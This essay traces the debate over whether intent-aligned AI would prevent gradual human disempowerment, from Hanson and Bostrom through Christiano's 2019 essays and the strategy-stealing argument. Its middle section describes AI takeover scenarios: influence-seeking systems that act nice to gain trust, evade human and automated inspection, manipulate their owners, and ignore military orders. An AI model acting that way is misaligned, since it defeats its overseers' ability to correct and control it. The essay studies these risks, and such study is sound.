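# How the debate over intent alignment and gradual disempowerment developed

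## The question and the concepts behind it

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Gradual disempowerment is a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that happens without AI systems joining forces to seize power. Researchers in AI safety have disagreed for years about whether intent alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment. The dispute began before the term "gradual disempowerment" became common with a January 2025 paper of that title.

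The debate is about whether humanity could gradually lose control of its economy, governments and culture even if every AI system reliably tried to do what the person or organisation using it wanted.

An invented case illustrates the question. The board of a cement company appoints an AI system as chief executive. The system does what the board asks and does not lie to the directors or hide money from them. Every other cement company does the same, and soon so do the quarries, shipping lines and banks. The AI executives make deals with one another faster than any director can follow, so the board settles for a monthly report, and later a yearly one. The company makes money throughout. Who controls it after ten years?

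The directors are arguably in control, since they can still dismiss the AI chief executive and it would not resist. But they could replace it only with a similar system, they no longer understand the contracts that keep the kilns running, and returning to human management would put the company out of business within months, so one could also argue from the same facts that they are not in control.

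Part of the trouble is the word "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that writing on the subject often leaves the word undefined, and proposes an account in which control includes deciding what one wants as well as getting it. The cement board gets what it asks for, but it is less clear whether it still decides what to ask for if everything it knows about its options comes from its chief executive's reports. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in a long research agenda called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, look at what people need in order to delegate to AI successfully. People need to understand how a system works and what it will do, to be able to give it instructions, and to be able to keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down. After ten years the cement board can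 still give instructions, but it understands very little, and shutting the system down would mean losing the company.

### What intent alignment covers

The definition comes from an April 2018 blog post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, and noted that this was much narrower than some other definitions. Critch and Krueger, for example, take alignment to mean that a system behaves well by the values of some other entity, which might be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The name "intent alignment" distinguishes Christiano's sense from the wider ones. He used the name in a 2019 talk and in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, where his definition was essentially the same.

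Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer, H, wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives rather than knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even though H prefers oranges. (Philosophers would call this definition de dicto, because the assistant aims at "what H wants" even if it is wrong about what that is.) An aligned system would also try to handle its doubts as H would like, by weighing how much the choice of fruit matters to H against how annoying H would find being asked, though it could get that wrong too.

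So an AI that tries to help may be incompetent or unwise. Christiano allows that an aligned system can make moral and psychological errors, and his definition doesn't cover fixing them unless they stop the system from trying to do what H wants. An aligned system may also be bad for other people, because the definition mentions only A and H. If the cement company's board wants to close a plant that employs half a town, an aligned chief executive tries to close it, and considers the town only as far as the directors care about it. Christiano also thinks an aligned system could build an unaligned AI while trying to build another aligned one, a mistake that bears directly on the later debate.

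Christiano defined the word narrowly for practical reasons. He wrote that a broader definition would be defensible, but that it would include many problems he considered much less urgent and that probably called for quite different techniques. His 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*, charted the task of making AI go well in three parts: alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. The whole dispute can be framed as where on this chart to put the danger that people lose their influence. It belongs under alignment if only badly motivated AI could cause it. If well-motivated AI could cause it too, a good part of the danger belongs under coping with impacts, and that part would remain even if alignment were solved. How much "aligned" should cover became a separate dispute in 2021.

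Christiano also called his definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system's motive may not be the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but that is not what motivates them. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. The cement board wants a good quarter, and presumably it also wants to be running the company in ten years. The definition alone does not settle what the chief executive should do when these conflict.

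### The working vocabulary

Christiano calls the party that an AI system serves its "operator". Economists and lawyers have an older term, "principal", for the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. A principal can be an institution. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single party when it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one human, but they leave open when that condition holds. The nine directors are one principal while they agree, but may become several if they fall out.

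Single-single alignment is the intent alignment of one AI system with one principal. The term resembles ARCHES's labels for types of delegation, which give the number of human parties first and the number of AI systems second. Multi-multi delegation therefore means that many principals hand decisions to many interacting AI systems. The cement company by itself is a single-single case, and the cement industry is a multi-multi case. The shift from one company to the whole industry may be quick, because whoever built the first AI chief executive would have a strong incentive to sell more copies.

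An alignment tax is the extra cost of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If an honest AI chief executive closes two per cent fewer deals than an unscrupulous one, the lost deals are the tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *alignment tax*, credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading particular companies or helping whole groups to coordinate, or researchers can reduce it, by making algorithms easier to align or favouring those that already are.

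A multipolar outcome is a future in which several powers with advanced AI, such as states or companies, coexist and none dominates. This matters to the debate because the powers may keep competing, and no single authority can make them stop.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party gives up a safeguard because its rivals do, though all of them would prefer that none did. Suppose the board of every cement company wants a person to read each contract before the company signs it. One board drops the rule and saves a few days on every deal, so the others drop it too. The companies are again evenly matched, but nobody reads the contracts anymore.

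Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to influence what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could ruin civilisation, treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and collapse, since people might be numerous and prosperous yet have no meaningful say in where civilisation goes. The loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. The analysis therefore distinguishes the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they have lost it for good. That seems right, since a board could be powerless for a decade and recover. Formal authority is a poor guide to either quantity, because people can keep it after losing their effective influence. Someone also still has to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

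"Disempowerment" can also describe something that happens to individuals. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, is about whether a user sees reality accurately, has a sense of what matters to them and acts on it. A person can do all of that and still live in a world that runs against their values, so collective disempowerment can happen without the individual kind. The study suggests a link between the two, because teams of humans and AI assistants may outcompete humans who work alone. If the output of those teams departs from what humans by themselves would have valued, a growing share of economically and culturally important work will too.

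### Three different ways to lose control

People who worry about "losing control to AI" may have quite different events in mind.

AI systems might seize power. In the cement industry, this would mean that the AI executives had their own aims from the start, or acquired them later, and stopped obeying their boards. Christiano's stock example in the AXRP interview is a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system is, by definition, not intent aligned. If all AI systems were intent aligned and stayed that way, this kind of revolt would not happen.

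A few humans might use AI to seize power, which is usually called power concentration. For example, a minister or the head of an AI company could use many obedient systems to push everyone else aside. Alignment need not have failed in any of these systems, since each may be doing just what its principal wants. Humans would still be in control, though very few of them.

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that humans in general lose influence without anyone seizing it. For example, cement companies might have AI chief executives that all obey their boards, with no director plotting anything. The boards' decisions could still have less and less effect, as could those of the workers, the customers and the governments that tax the cement.

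Gradual disempowerment differs from the other outcomes in that nobody, human or machine, is carrying out a plan to take what people lose. Speed does not distinguish them, because a seizure of power can also be slow. Among the abilities that could make an AI system unstoppable, Critch and Krueger list the social skill to manipulate nations into giving up their resources, either suddenly or gradually. The outcomes can also occur in the same history. Boards that have stopped reading their contracts, for example, would be easy for a machine or a fellow director to rob.

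Official language tends to blur the differences, so a reader who sees "loss of control" without a definition cannot tell which danger the writer means. The phrase typically refers to a takeover by misaligned AI, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for any scenario in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear path back. Its definition covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, and it names the slow growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as another route to losing control.

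One can also doubt that the three dangers are separate. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson praised the 2025 paper as a way to understand the role of competition and social structure in misalignment and power concentration. On this reading, gradual disempowerment is more an account of how the world might reach the other two outcomes than an alternative to them.

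### The two answers

One answer to the disputed question is that aligned AI would prevent the loss. People want, among other things, to keep their influence. An AI system that is really trying to do what its principal wants would warn the principal when they were about to lose influence, and would help them keep it. The cement company's board would hear about the problem in time, from an adviser at least as capable as any director.

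The opposite answer is that people can lose power through competition and institutions even when their AI obeys them. The board may understand the warning and go ahead anyway, because companies that hold back lose customers to those that do not. Markets and states respond to many pressures besides any one principal's wishes, and many obedient systems may together produce a result that none of their principals asked for.

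Not everyone on this side is sure of it. One of the 2025 paper's authors, commenting on LessWrong under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. (In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone.) The author was not certain of this, and thought it depended on the empirical question of whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In the comment's example, several local governments are in an arms race, and each has its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to bind their governments to fixed positions before the talks began, leaving nothing to negotiate.

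## Before 2019: competition among machines that people were assumed to control

The arms race between AI diplomats is a recent version of a worry that predates most of the terms now used to discuss it. From the late 1990s, a few economists, philosophers and bloggers described futures in which competition destroys what people care about, in most cases without any machine revolting. They more or less took for granted that colonists, owners and companies would get what they asked for from their technology, and looked at what could still go wrong.

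### A race for unclaimed stars

The earliest of these analyses, the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), uses economic theory to predict how a civilisation would spread between the stars, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens doing so. In his model, a colony settles at a star, grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that found new colonies. The colonists choose their own strategies and their equipment obeys them. Hanson assumes that colonies differ in their values and act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in stars no one has reached, so whoever lands first gets the star.

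If the colonies at the front of the expansion are growing in number, some can give up a little of that growth for speed by launching sooner or flying farther. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. In Hanson's model, the front settles on the seed travel distance x and the time between generations T that maximize the speed x/T, while keeping G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip, at least 1. At that maximum G is normally exactly 1, so a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds and expect one to survive.

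A colony can choose to stay put and build a lasting civilisation, but others will take the next stars. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

Much depends on the lack of property rights. On a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson explained that such rights would be hard to establish because the colonists already travel at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch someone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with the lead. Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat their environment would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

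### Outsourcing to loyal modules

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to human minds. He imagines "uploads", people whose brains run as software. An upload that is bad at arithmetic rents an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module. This last module reads the upload's goals and is supposed to "manage my assets so as best to fulfill my goals", as an imagined customer puts it.

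Things still go wrong even though these machines are about as loyal as a machine can be. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so they lose ground to those who outsource more of it. The economy could end up as a mass of immensely productive modules, with no conscious being left to benefit. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humour, art and friendship no longer help anybody compete. Bostrom didn't predict either outcome. He used them to argue against the belief that evolution tends towards the good.

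Bostrom also noticed that "outcompeted" can mean two things. People with humane interests might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He thought the milder outcome would still be a disaster because of everything they could have done with a larger share.

Bostrom's remedy was political. A country could tax outsourcing and subsidise humane ways of living, but if it acted alone it would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would then operate between countries. Only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, would have no outside rivals. This could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom acknowledged that creating one might also raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

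### Compete first, spend later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued that humane values would lose very little in a race like Hanson's. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time: the Locusts, who want only to expand, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. The Eudaimonians would fall behind if they used resources for happy lives early, because the Locusts would put theirs into more probes. They can avoid this by expanding just as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies accessible to them, and only then using what they hold to create happy lives.

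The Eudaimonians' one handicap during the race is the extra instructions their probes carry. Any probe needs a vast store of data to navigate and to build more probes. Shulman guessed that an order to produce welfare later, or just to obey commands sent later, might increase that data by one part in a billion. Data makes up little of a probe's mass, so the loss of speed might be one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is trivial next to the random variation in the distances between stars.

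In an endless race even that handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman answered that the expanding universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so selection can favour the faster side only a limited number of times. (*Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the related point that Hanson's short hops imply many generations of colonists, whereas long-range colonisation needs few.) Shulman also expected values to survive the trip, because computers can compare copies of their data and correct the errors, which animals cannot do with their genes. And as space filled up, extra speed would gain less and less, so the Eudaimonians could stop wasting resources on it well before the end.

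One reader accepted all this for a civilisation that was patient enough and held a large part of the original frontier, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

The argument works only if the two sides start out roughly level and their machines carry their makers' values faithfully. Shulman thought that any civilisation able to build fast probes could write instructions that did this, but he treated the choice of what to write as a separate problem. Above all, property must be secure, so that the Eudaimonians can keep what they have won once they stop racing and begin to spend. A reader asked whether they could defend a captured star system against neighbours who went on investing in attack. Shulman pointed to the size of interstellar distances, and added that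 a threatened civilisation could at least use up its resources quickly. Households and small countries on Earth have no such distances to protect them, and it is unclear what would count as the end of the race here. The argument therefore seems a good deal weaker for an economy than for a galaxy.

Bostrom had considered nearly the same idea in 2004, when he asked whether people could invest in joyless but efficient enterprises and enjoy the proceeds later. He doubted it for three reasons. Property rights might fail, through open robbery or laws the stronger party had lobbied for. Later generations might not share the founders' values. And everyone might want humane life to continue while relying on others to sustain it. Shulman's error correction is a fair reply to part of the worry about values but does not address the worry about property.

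Five years before defining alignment, Christiano (2013) extended the argument to wealth and politics in *Why might the future be good?* Christiano reasoned that patient investors earn more and so end up with much of the wealth, and that people who care about government in a hundred years will use their influence on that rather than on winning today. Selection therefore favours patient people, whatever they want influence for. A commenter objected that agents with such stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition. Christiano conceded that values could shift during the change to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle it above 50 per cent but below 90. The idea of saving first reappeared in 2021 as a calculation about savings rates.

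### Wages, and living on capital

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a chapter on multipolar outcomes that is mostly ordinary economics. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter supposes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under little regulation and strong protection of property. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute. If a program that does an accountant's work costs two dollars an hour to run, employers have no reason to pay a human accountant more than about two dollars an hour, which may not be enough to live on.

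Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such economy in detail. An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain, able to do that person's job. Ems are cheap to copy, so good workers are never scarce for long, and competition pushes their wages down towards the cost of running them. Bostrom's 2004 paper had already described this mechanism. A population of uploads could double in days, faster than any economy can grow, and a state that guaranteed every new copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

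Humans in these accounts don't necessarily starve, because they can own capital, which now includes highly productive machines. Someone with shares may become very rich without working, while someone with none depends on charity or redistribution. People lose the value of their labour without losing control of any machine, so they have to live off their property, as the Eudaimonians did. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) later challenged this reliance on property. It grants that humanity could live as a rentier class, on the income from what it owns, and that this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human perspective, but says we should not expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

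### How companies could come to trade only with one another

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, brought the worry about competition to a much larger audience. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which takes the figure of Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, describes many situations that everyone dislikes but no one can leave. In one of them, rats on a fertile island spend their free time on art until their population reaches the limit of the food supply. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander finds the same race to the bottom among companies and states. Most of his examples, which include arms races and sweatshops, don't involve intelligent machines.

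He brought the machines in two years later. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, starts from a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers support their families and the chief executive would like a yacht. At the far end of the chain a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice. The human purposes then drop out one at a time:

1. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. Each change is good for profits.
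2. An investment fund that is itself run by an algorithm takes over the shares.
3. The company stops making batteries for family cars and makes them for lorries that carry raw materials to other companies.
4. Every other company does the same. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which produce goods for more automated companies.

Such an economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and by today's measures it would be growing. Alexander's simplest version has two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each will take the other's product in place of money if the price is low enough. They could supply each other indefinitely, even if no one else wanted steel.

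Alexander had doubts about this. The first companies must sell to people, the next to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every chain of demand should end with something a person wants. Chains of ownership should also end with human shareholders, though he was not sure of that. Nobody would pay to set up a closed loop on purpose. But one could form by accident, or through drift if each layer of companies served the layer below it slightly wrongly. As an invented example, if each layer kept 99 per cent of what the layer below wanted, the hundredth would keep about 37 per cent.

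*Ascended Economy?* also connects competition with alignment, three years before the essays that made the connection central. Shareholders want a company to make money without doing harm, but "make money" is much easier to specify and measure. Alexander argued that once programs run the companies, regulating business becomes the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Part of what goes wrong in his story is therefore an ordinary alignment failure. He did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

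### Structural risk

By early 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed a "structural perspective", which involves examining how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who use it, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

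Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped states find one another's hidden missiles, because even a government with purely defensive aims would then be under pressure to strike early.

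Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to know why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. They apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, although the crash looked like an accident caused by a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Regulators and courts can reduce such pressure within a country, but there is no higher authority to do so between countries.

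The Uber case shows that an accident can have structural causes, so the labels overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post, concludes that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". That seems right, and it means that calling a danger structural doesn't settle whether better-aligned systems would reduce it. Critch published his story of the Production Web in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and named structural risk and both of Alexander's essays among its forerunners.

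### The question nobody put

None of these writers asked directly whether machines loyal to their separate owners would help those owners escape the competition, though several came close. Bostrom's executive module manages an upload's assets faithfully, but it never warns the upload that everyone is about to lose, or negotiates a halt with other uploads' modules. Shulman's probes preserve their makers' values, yet the makers still have to race. In the Moloch essay, Alexander put his hope in a single superintelligence on humanity's side, strong enough to end all the competitions at once, which is closer to Bostrom's singleton than to a loyal adviser for each owner. In 2016 he wondered whether automated companies might agree on a rule of law among themselves, but he imagined them doing so to protect economic growth. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to norms and treaties made by people. None of them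 discussed whether the AI chief executives of rival cement companies could arrange a truce for their boards, or whether the boards would accept it.

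## 2019: "What failure looks like" and the strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Christiano published two essays that people on both sides of the later dispute cited. The March essay, *What failure looks like*, describes how people could lose control of society if their AI systems are not intent aligned. The September essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, comes closer to the question that earlier writers had not addressed. In it, Christiano considers whether people with loyal AI could keep their share of influence in competition with AI that is loyal to nobody.

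### Getting what we can measure

Christiano began the March essay by rejecting the stereotype of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. He expected companies and governments to be using AI widely before anything went badly wrong. (If progress were fast enough, he thought, much the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab.)

His first scenario depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, without understanding why they work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the right answer depends on what kind of society he wants, and nobody can quickly measure whether he chose well. There is a similar gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control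 over resources. Institutions already favour what they can measure. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for achieving any goal that people know how to measure.

So people use proxies, which work for a while. Profit is a fair sign that a company gives its customers something they want. But Christiano expected that under much stronger optimisation, profit would eventually come mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces that aim for few complaints and a public sense of safety would hide their failures and silence complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change something, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

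People would notice some of this and respond with better proxies and the occasional ban. Eventually the repairs would become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand them to systems that also learn by trial and error and aim at something measurable. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals could reasonably argue about whether the machines' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and in 2021 he gave a longer version in "Another (outer) alignment failure story".

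Christiano's scenario describes a failure of intent alignment, though someone who first read it in 2025 could easily take it for an account of gradual disempowerment, since nobody stages a coup, owners keep their titles, and competition punishes the cautious. The adviser works to make the investor feel that the world has changed, when the investor wants to actually change it. By Christiano's own definition that adviser is not intent aligned, and he introduced both of the essay's scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In the example of the cement company, the AI chief executive tells the board the truth, and the directors still lose control. In Christiano's scenario, the system has learned to optimise the monthly report itself, so the board's contentment is no evidence that the company is doing well.

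The boundary was not entirely clear even then. In the comments, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, listed several further dangers and asked where they belonged. Christiano sorted them into factors that made his scenarios worse and problems that had little to do with intent alignment, but Dai would have classified two of them differently. The first was that AI systems can copy themselves or merge their goals, so AI-run organisations could grow without the coordination problems that limit human ones. Christiano treated this as an aggravating factor, while Dai thought it was separate from alignment. The second was a propaganda war between AI systems that leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano thought this had little to do with intent alignment, but Dai thought it looked like an extreme case of getting what we can measure.

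### Systems that seek influence

In Christiano's second scenario, some systems do not have the intended goal. Training tries out a great many policies, or ways of deciding what to do in a given situation, and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims to increase its own influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. The score therefore cannot distinguish it from a policy that does its job.

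Christiano said that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He was worried because influence is useful for many goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes successful policies gradually, because a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

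AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining it. People can catch such systems only if they understand more than the systems do. Once the systems can outthink them, people need automated inspectors, which may also seek influence.

At first these systems would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail spectacularly, for example when an automated company disappeared with the money. But if people handled small incidents well, there might never be a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt an expensive response. Society would come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once, and they would then have less incentive to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures. Christiano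 called this "going out with a bang", but he also described a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted the cascade. He argued that the most influential systems would lose the most from a collapse, so they would have a reason to police one another. All the world's leaders could in principle launch coups on the same day, and the world might not recover, but he did not think this made it likely. Dai replied that simultaneous coups do not take much coordination, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time. He thought that today's leaders refrain mainly because they cannot see what they would gain. Ngo said he was mostly questioning whether this particular failure would happen, and was unsure about the more general danger.

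### The missing armies

Carl Shulman complained in another comment that Christiano's wording systematically misled readers into thinking that no machines seized power by force. He cited as evidence a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first scenario as one of human irrelevance more than extinction and took "influence" to mean influence over people, such as investors or members of Congress. Shulman understood the scenarios to end with AI systems controlling military force that even a united humanity could not defeat, and he thought Christiano should say so.

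Christiano accepted much of this. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he agreed that readers had misunderstood the end state. He had concentrated on the earlier stage because it was the last point at which people could have acted. He thought perhaps a year would pass between people losing the ability to steer events and robots taking over. He considered the most misleading sentence to be the last one of the first scenario, which describes human values surviving as one force among many while people spread through the stars.

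Christiano didn't think badly specified goals would lead to killing in the short term. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid it, for example by training them to bring about events that people would rate as acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after society had gone badly wrong. Shulman asked whether such a system would tamper with the cameras, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano answered that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought it would most likely be a near miss, in which they had at least dealt with cheating as crude as camera tampering.

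Shulman also thought that halfway states were unstable, a point that bears more directly on the later debate. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly everything. If he was right, a long period of comfortable powerlessness is improbable, and the most one could expect is a patchwork in which machines have taken over some countries while people still run others. The argument assumes that people would know there was something to repair. In Christiano's first scenario many do not, because the systems that cause the damage also produce the evidence about it.

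### How 99 groups could keep 99 per cent

In September Christiano considered a world in which some AI is aligned and some is not. He asked how much of the long-run future people should expect to get if they control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent.

He took his answer from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. If the human side is divided into 99 groups, each holding 1 per cent and as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal players. If every human group then does what the AI does, the players are interchangeable and should all do equally well on average. Their shares add up to 1, so each player gets 1/100 and the human groups get 99/100 between them.

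Taylor proved a general version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game each of *n* players chooses an action. A rule then turns all the actions, together with some unknown fact about the world, into shares that are never negative and always add up to 1. The rule is symmetric, which means that players who swap actions also swap shares. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1, and suppose that one coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the strategy of its opponents. Taylor showed that this coalition can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be:

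1. Split the large coalition into *k* − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing coalition. Any players left over can do as they like.
2. Let each team choose its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the opponents use.
3. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the opponents. Call it *s*.
4. There are *k* such shares, counting the opponents' own, and together they cannot exceed 1. So *s* is at most 1/*k*, and the large coalition gets the rest.

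Setting *k* to 100 gives the case of the 99 groups. The groups don't need to coordinate with one another or know why a strategy works. If the AI has found an odd strategy that works, they can copy it.

The players left over in step 1 can make a difference, as a simple game shows. Five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour split the money. Two players who agree to choose different colours will always beat the other three. If all three choose blue, one of the pair loses a dollar and the other wins four. If two choose blue and one chooses red, one of the pair loses a dollar and the other wins $1.50. When the payoffs are rescaled into shares that add up to 1, the three can't guarantee themselves more than half, although they are 60 per cent of the players. A majority therefore can't always secure a proportional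 share, and the argument works best when the minority is small.

To apply the result to the real world, Christiano needed what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

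Taylor had already seen one difficulty. In her game an action is the same for everybody, but in the world the best way to gain resources depends on one's position. A firm in the mountains, for example, couldn't copy a firm that got rich from shipping because it had a harbour. People would need to copy the way their opponent turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not think it obvious how to do that. Christiano answered that an aligned AI would take whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy and apply it to its own user's position, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. He thought solving alignment should provide this ability.

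The word "flexible" matters in the assumption because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. They need influence in a form that lets them decide later, such as money, computing power or control of an institution that will still take instructions. An AI with the fixed goal of making paperclips can commit its resources to that goal at any time. Someone who leaves a fortune to a foundation with a fixed and foolish purpose has affected the future but has not kept any flexible influence over it. Christiano suggested that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as it would by following a plan that is useful for many different long-term goals.

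Dai pointed out that people used the phrase to mean the assumption itself, the research goal of making it true, or a stronger claim that an equal share of influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano had meant it as something to assume for the sake of argument, and he agreed that the research goal deserved a better name.

Even if the assumption holds, it preserves only humans' combined share of influence. One human group could still lose everything to another without changing the 99 per cent. The argument also takes the starting shares as given, which favours people who own land or companies over people whose only influence comes from their work.

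### Eleven ways it could fail

Most of the September essay is about how the assumption could break down. Christiano listed eleven ways, which fall roughly into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Ways the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
| Agents with their own agendas | AI may be hard to align; institutions may also pursue goals of their own |
| Human vulnerability | People have to stay alive; others can change what they want; some values are easier to argue for |
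| Dealings between rivals | Threats favour some values over others; reckless actors take risks that others refuse; some parties find it easier to unite |
| What people care about | Values change from one generation to the next; people want things besides long-run influence |
| Speculative | Strange possibilities involving simulated worlds |

Of the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, Christiano was most concerned about the difficulty of aligning AI. If capable AI can only be built to maximize paperclips, then building it is a useful strategy only for people who value paperclips, and people with other values can't copy it. This is also the only failure on his list that aligning AI would eliminate by definition.

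Long before AI, people had trouble keeping institutions to their goals, especially when the goals were hard to check. A fund meant to earn the highest return is fairly easy to keep honest, because anyone can check the return. A foundation meant to make a country's public life wiser is much harder to supervise, and after thirty years it may be serving mainly its own staff. If AI makes both ten times as effective, the fund's owners get what they wanted, but the foundation's donors perhaps do not. Lukas Finnveden, who grouped the failures in a comment, noticed that several of them have this source. It is easier to build both AI and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and easier to unite people around simple goals. This resembles the problem with measurement described in the March essay, but with institutions it can arise even when every AI system does what its operators intend.

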